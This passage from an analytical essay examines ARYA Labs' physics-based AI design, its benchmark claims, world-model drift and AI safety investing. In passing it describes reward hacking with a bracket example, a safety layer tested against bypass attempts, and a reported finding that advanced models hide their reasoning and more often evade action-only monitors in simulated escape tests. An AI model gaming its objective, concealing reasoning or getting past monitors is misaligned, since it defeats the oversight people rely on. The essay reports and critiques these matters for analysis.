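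The partners mentioned dozens of companies in areas such as computer vision and privacy-preserving AI, but in their announcements from 2024 and March 2025 they named none they had funded. They also didn't say how many start-ups they had turned down on ethical grounds or persuaded to change a product. Without those numbers, an outsider can't tell whether the evaluation ever affected a decision.

Other investors have given outsiders more to examine. Mozilla Ventures' *At the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) names companies in the firm's portfolio, including Credo AI, which works on AI governance, so anyone can look up what they sell. Illumen Capital, which invests in other funds, trains its fund managers and the companies they invest in to notice and interrupt bias, according to ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI*. To show that the training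 works, Illumen would need to compare the companies' decisions before and after it, as our bank compares its approval rates.

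## Whether safety can be built into an AI system's design

Dobrin wants safety to be built into an AI system while it is being designed, before auditors and investors usually see it. In August 2024, almost a year before he founded ARYA Labs, he published a podcast episode on AI "designed from the ground up to be ethical", which Dobrin and Rudd list in the newsletter's archive. He has since become much more specific about the design, which he now sells.

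### Three sources of danger

In "Crash Testing, Seatbelts & Speed Limits", a September 2024 issue of his newsletter, Dobrin traced the dangers of AI to the system itself, hostile people and ordinary users. A system may behave in ways its makers didn't intend or can't explain. Attackers may corrupt the data a model learns from or craft inputs that fool it. Users may trust a model too much or misread its output.

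One danger from the system itself is reward hacking, in which an AI scores well on its stated objective without doing what its makers wanted. For example, engineers might ask an AI to design the lightest bracket that passes a simulated load test, but the test presses on only one point. The AI could put nearly all the metal under that point, producing a bracket that passes the test but snaps when someone knocks it from the side.

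Dobrin urged founders and investors to learn the AI Safety Levels (ASL), a scale of how much catastrophic risk an AI system poses. A chess program is at ASL-1. He put many models of the time at ASL-2 because they showed early signs of danger, such as giving instructions for harmful activities, but couldn't yet cause large-scale harm. ASL-3 systems would make catastrophic misuse more likely, and he wanted them to have safety audits and "non-removable kill switches". He reserved ASL-4 for highly autonomous systems that approach or exceed human ability at mental work.

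Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had introduced these levels a year earlier in its Responsible Scaling Policy, modelling them on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Dobrin's first three levels follow that policy closely. His ASL-4 is more specific than Anthropic's, because the company had put off defining that level until its models came closer to it. In October 2024 Anthropic changed the scheme so that the levels described sets of safeguards, and a model needed a stricter set once its abilities passed a stated threshold. It first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its policy's threshold for AI that accelerates AI progress.

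The levels don't help much with ordinary business decisions. A loan model that unfairly refuses thousands of people would still be at ASL-1, because it can't cause a catastrophe.

For the most dangerous systems, Dobrin pointed to proposals for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Those inspectors can weigh uranium and seal containers, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so an AI agency would probably have to monitor the large data centres where companies train such models.

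### Safety as part of the architecture

By 2026 Dobrin was arguing that safety should come from a system's architecture, the way its parts fit together. In "Worlds Over Words", a *TECH-EXTRA* issue, he told investors that companies that had built safety into the architecture, "not as a policy layer", had an advantage in regulated industries. A policy layer might be a written instruction telling a chatbot not to give medical advice, which users can sometimes get around.

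He also thinks language models are the wrong foundation for work with physical consequences. They learn from text how people describe a bridge failing under load, which is different from learning how a bridge fails. They also write one fragment at a time and build on what they have written, so an early mistake can carry forward. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has made the same criticism for years. It applies best to a model working alone, because a model that can run an engineering simulator doesn't have to work out from text how the bridge will fail.

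Dobrin and Chmiel described ARYA's alternative in March 2026. It uses many small models instead of one large one. Each has 10,000 to 100,000 parameters and one narrow job, such as predicting how a beam bends. Some learn from data, and others solve a known equation. The system compares a learned model's answer with the equation's result, and uses the equation's result if the two differ too much.

ARYA also stores the inputs, model versions and intermediate calculations behind every output, so an investigator can replay a decision. An engineer can delete one small model without retraining the others, for example when a customer wants the data it learned from erased. These are advantages over a large neural network, from which nobody can yet reliably remove one piece of knowledge.

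The physics rules would reject the bad bracket only if someone had written a rule about knocks from the side. Physical laws alone wouldn't be enough, because a bracket that snaps obeys them too. In ARYA's system for drug factories, the useful rules include safety limits on heat, which people have to choose.

A safety layer above the rules is meant to keep people in control as the system becomes more autonomous. Dobrin and Chmiel say that no part of the system can switch it off, including the part that rewrites the system's own code. In their tests, it blocked all 40 attempts to get round it. That is encouraging but limited evidence. A layer that failed against one attack in 20 would still block all 40 independent attempts about one time in eight, and real attackers would keep looking for an attack that worked.

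Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that this layer is "not a statement on social or ethical alignment". That limitation matters for their defence product, which uses only physics equations to calculate how to guide a weapon to its target. A prediction error could kill the wrong people, but an accurate system could still be used to hit a hospital. By default a human must approve the system's actions, though the customer can change that setting. Yet at the end of the paper they claim that their safety framework keeps the system "aligned with human values", which goes well beyond their earlier statement.

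Their design also includes a component that finds and removes unnecessary constraints but leaves safety-critical ones in place. This is safe only if someone labels each constraint correctly. If an engineer labels a reactor's temperature limit as an efficiency constraint, the component may remove it.

The paper is inconsistent about how widely customers use the system. The introduction lists three industries where ARYA is in production and, a few paragraphs later, seven. One of its main examples, a model of a NASA telescope, was a demonstration that ARYA Labs built from public data.

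### What the benchmark results show

Dobrin and Chmiel tested ARYA on nine benchmarks and ranked it first on six. They compared it mainly with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced with stronger models. Besides the results below, ARYA came first on WorldArena, a test of robot planning.

| Test | Task | ARYA | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | Answer questions about cause and effect | 99.89% | GPT-5.2: 67.8%; Claude Opus 4.6: 50.9%, or 87.2% with better prompting |
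| PhysReason | Solve physics problems | 73.3 | DeepSeek-R1: 56.8; Claude Opus 4.6: 21.8 |
| FrontierScience | Answer PhD-level science questions | 37.5% | GPT-5.2: 7.5%, or 25.8% in published results |
| World of Workflows | Predict side effects in business software | 30.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 28.1% |
| CausalBench | Find causal links in data | 74.5% | Claude Opus 4.6: 82.2% |
| BigCodeBench | Write short programs | 80.5% | Claude Opus 4.6: 88.5% |
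| SWE-bench | Fix faults in real software | 0% | Devin: 55.0% |
| AI Safety Index | Safety score | 100% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 25% |

CLadder tests whether a system can tell causation from correlation. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 80 to 90 per cent in mild cases and from 40 to 50 per cent in severe ones. Doctors give it mostly to severe cases, which make up 80 per cent of treated patients but only 20 per cent of untreated ones. Overall, 58 per cent of treated patients recover, compared with 72 per cent of untreated ones, so the drug looks harmful even though it helps in both mild and severe cases.

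Each CLadder question supplies the probabilities, and the right answers come from a formal calculation, so a system that turns the question back into a formula can score almost perfectly. This is a strength of ARYA's approach, but a hospital or a bank rarely gets all the causal information in the question. On CausalBench, where the system has to find the causal links itself, ARYA trailed both language models. The CLadder comparison also depends heavily on prompting, which changed Claude's score by 36 points.

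World of Workflows is more relevant to safety because it tests whether an AI can foresee how a change in one business database will affect others. ARYA led the system with the best published result by about six of the benchmark's 234 tasks, but fell short of a perfect match on more than two-thirds of them. A company shouldn't rely on either system to anticipate such effects without a person checking.

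The BigCodeBench score is hard to interpret because Dobrin and Chmiel treated the benchmark's reference answers, or "canonical solutions", as laws within ARYA's reasoning. A system with access to the answers isn't doing the same task as a model that has to write the program. Their explanation for ARYA's zero on SWE-bench, that it wasn't built for open-ended software work, is more convincing.

The perfect safety score is weaker evidence than it looks. Dobrin and Chmiel cite the summer 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on extreme risks. That index graded companies' practices rather than individual models, and it came out before Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scores of 100 and 25 per cent must therefore come from a different assessment. A company that scores its own product has the same conflict of interest as a bank that audits itself.

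They also claim that ARYA achieved its results with "zero neural network parameters", although elsewhere in the paper they describe an ARYA neural network that detects fetal heart rates. Both statements can be true if they left the neural networks out of the benchmark runs, but then the results don't cover the mixture of equations and neural networks that a hospital would buy.

### Why predictions drift

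Dobrin argued against rival world models in June 2026, in the *TECH-EXTRA* issue "Right Once Drift Wrong". A world model predicts one step ahead, treats that prediction as the new present, and predicts again. Suppose it overestimates a quantity by 1 per cent at each step. Its prediction will be about 10 per cent too high after 10 steps and about 170 per cent too high after 100, because 1.01 to the power of 100 is about 2.7. If the errors were random, some too high and some too low, they would partly cancel, and the prediction would typically be off by only about 10 per cent after 100 steps.

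He argues that the leading models make the first kind of error, basing this on a theorem from May 2026. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) studied a training method that compresses what a camera sees into a few internal numbers. They examined when those numbers match the quantities that drive the scene, such as a ball's position and speed. The method rewards a model for giving similar numbers to related views, such as two nearby video frames, and pushes the overall distribution of the numbers towards a bell curve.

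The method provably works when the real quantities are independent, follow a bell curve, and keep drifting back towards their average with some random noise. If a quantity has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next, a faithful internal copy does too, while a purely quadratic distortion has a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a purely cubic one about 0.73. Any distortion lowers the model's score, so the best possible model is a faithful copy, apart from a harmless rotation. Among worlds where conditions are stable and the noise is simply added, only the bell curve provably gives this guarantee.

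Dobrin points out that thrown stones, boiling water and turbulent air don't behave like this. In such a world, he writes, the model goes back to building a pretty map that leads you into a lake. That overstates the theorem. Klindt and colleagues found that, under their other assumptions, the model's internal numbers still rise and fall with the real ones whatever the distribution, so the result is more like a map with some streets stretched and others squeezed.

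Their experiment with a simulated robot arm gives more reason to doubt the method. When they trained a model on random arm positions drawn from a bell curve, it recovered the joint angles well, scoring up to 0.95 out of 1. When they used goal-directed movements instead, the overall score never passed 0.5. Those movements broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once, but a robotics company's data would be much more like them than like random positions.

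Dobrin also cites a benchmark by Lucas Maes of the Mila institute and colleagues, including LeCun and Balestriero. In it, one world model pushed an object into place about half the time. Its success rate fell to about 12 per cent when the researchers changed the agent's colour, and to about 6 per cent when they changed the background colour. This is good evidence that today's world models can be fragile but, as Dobrin acknowledges, it doesn't show that his alternative would do better.

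### What Dobrin and Chmiel proved

*Identifiability Without Gaussianity* proposes giving the system the laws of physics instead of making it learn them. The system stores real quantities such as position and temperature and calculates the next state from the governing equation. If the equation is exactly right, the only error is from rounding, at most about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ per step. If those errors simply add up, the total takes about 45 trillion steps to reach 0.01.

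An obvious objection is that the argument is circular, since a system that already contains the right laws will predict correctly. Dobrin and Chmiel reply that discovering a law and applying it are separate tasks, and that their theorems cover only the second. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it makes the result less novel. Engineers have run known equations on computers for decades, and Dobrin and Chmiel used two existing open-source simulators for their engineering examples.

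Rounding is also rarely the largest error in practice. They simulated their test systems using a solver with a relative error tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, which is about 450,000 times larger than the rounding error. Measurements are much less precise than that. If a drone flies at 10 metres per second and its sensor reads 10.1, its predicted position will be 10 metres off after 100 seconds, even with perfect laws of motion.

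The claim that rival models drift without limit also depends on the assumption that their errors don't cancel or fade. In some systems they do fade. Suppose a heating system halves any error in the predicted temperature at each step, while the model adds a new error of 1 degree. The total error goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 degrees and never reaches 2, whether or not the temperatures follow a bell curve.

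Dobrin and Chmiel also make an argument that doesn't need this assumption. They argue that if a model's internal numbers are distorted, a linear formula for reading the real quantities from them will always leave some error. They calculated that this error would be between 8 and 32 per cent of each quantity's normal spread on their seven test systems. They concede that a more flexible formula, fitted to known measurements, might do better. They also trained no rival model, so the drift they show for competitors in the engineering examples is illustrative rather than measured.

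Dobrin told readers that a computer had checked the core theorems with no gaps. The checked proofs are correct, but they cover less than investors might think. For the theorem about rivals' drift, the computer confirmed that a fixed error, added repeatedly, eventually exceeds any limit. It did not check the assumption that the errors keep adding up, or the theorem from Klindt and colleagues that the argument depends on.

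Dobrin himself also acknowledges that his method needs laws that someone can write down and that it can't overcome chaos. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences grow so fast that even the exact equations soon stop giving useful predictions.

### Who writes the rules

A deterministic system makes disputed decisions easy to replay, but it also repeats its mistakes exactly. One of ARYA's models, which predicts whether two drugs interact, is 80 per cent accurate. If it wrongly clears a dangerous pair, it will clear that pair for every patient, and running it again won't reveal the error.

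Physics is even less useful for loan decisions, because no law of nature sets a fair ratio between two groups' approval rates. Engineers could make the bank's 0.80 threshold very hard to switch off, but that would make things worse if the bank had chosen the wrong number.

However, Dobrin's worry about adding safety afterwards has become more persuasive. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. In tests where researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. A company that depends on monitoring its AI will need some limits that hold even when the monitor misses something.

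A company can still use language models within those limits. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix faults in the code. Such proofs used to take experts years, and those for the operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years.

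Claude can make any number of mistakes while working on a proof, because the checker rejects a proof with a faulty step. ARYA does something similar when it tests a learned model's answer against an equation. In both cases, the guarantee comes from the strict check, so a company can use an unreliable model to propose answers as long as it can reliably reject the bad ones.

Someone still has to state exactly what the checker should prove. For one of the 123 libraries, the statement was that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Programmers broadly agree on what a memory error is, but lenders, regulators and refused applicants have no such agreement about what makes a loan decision fair.
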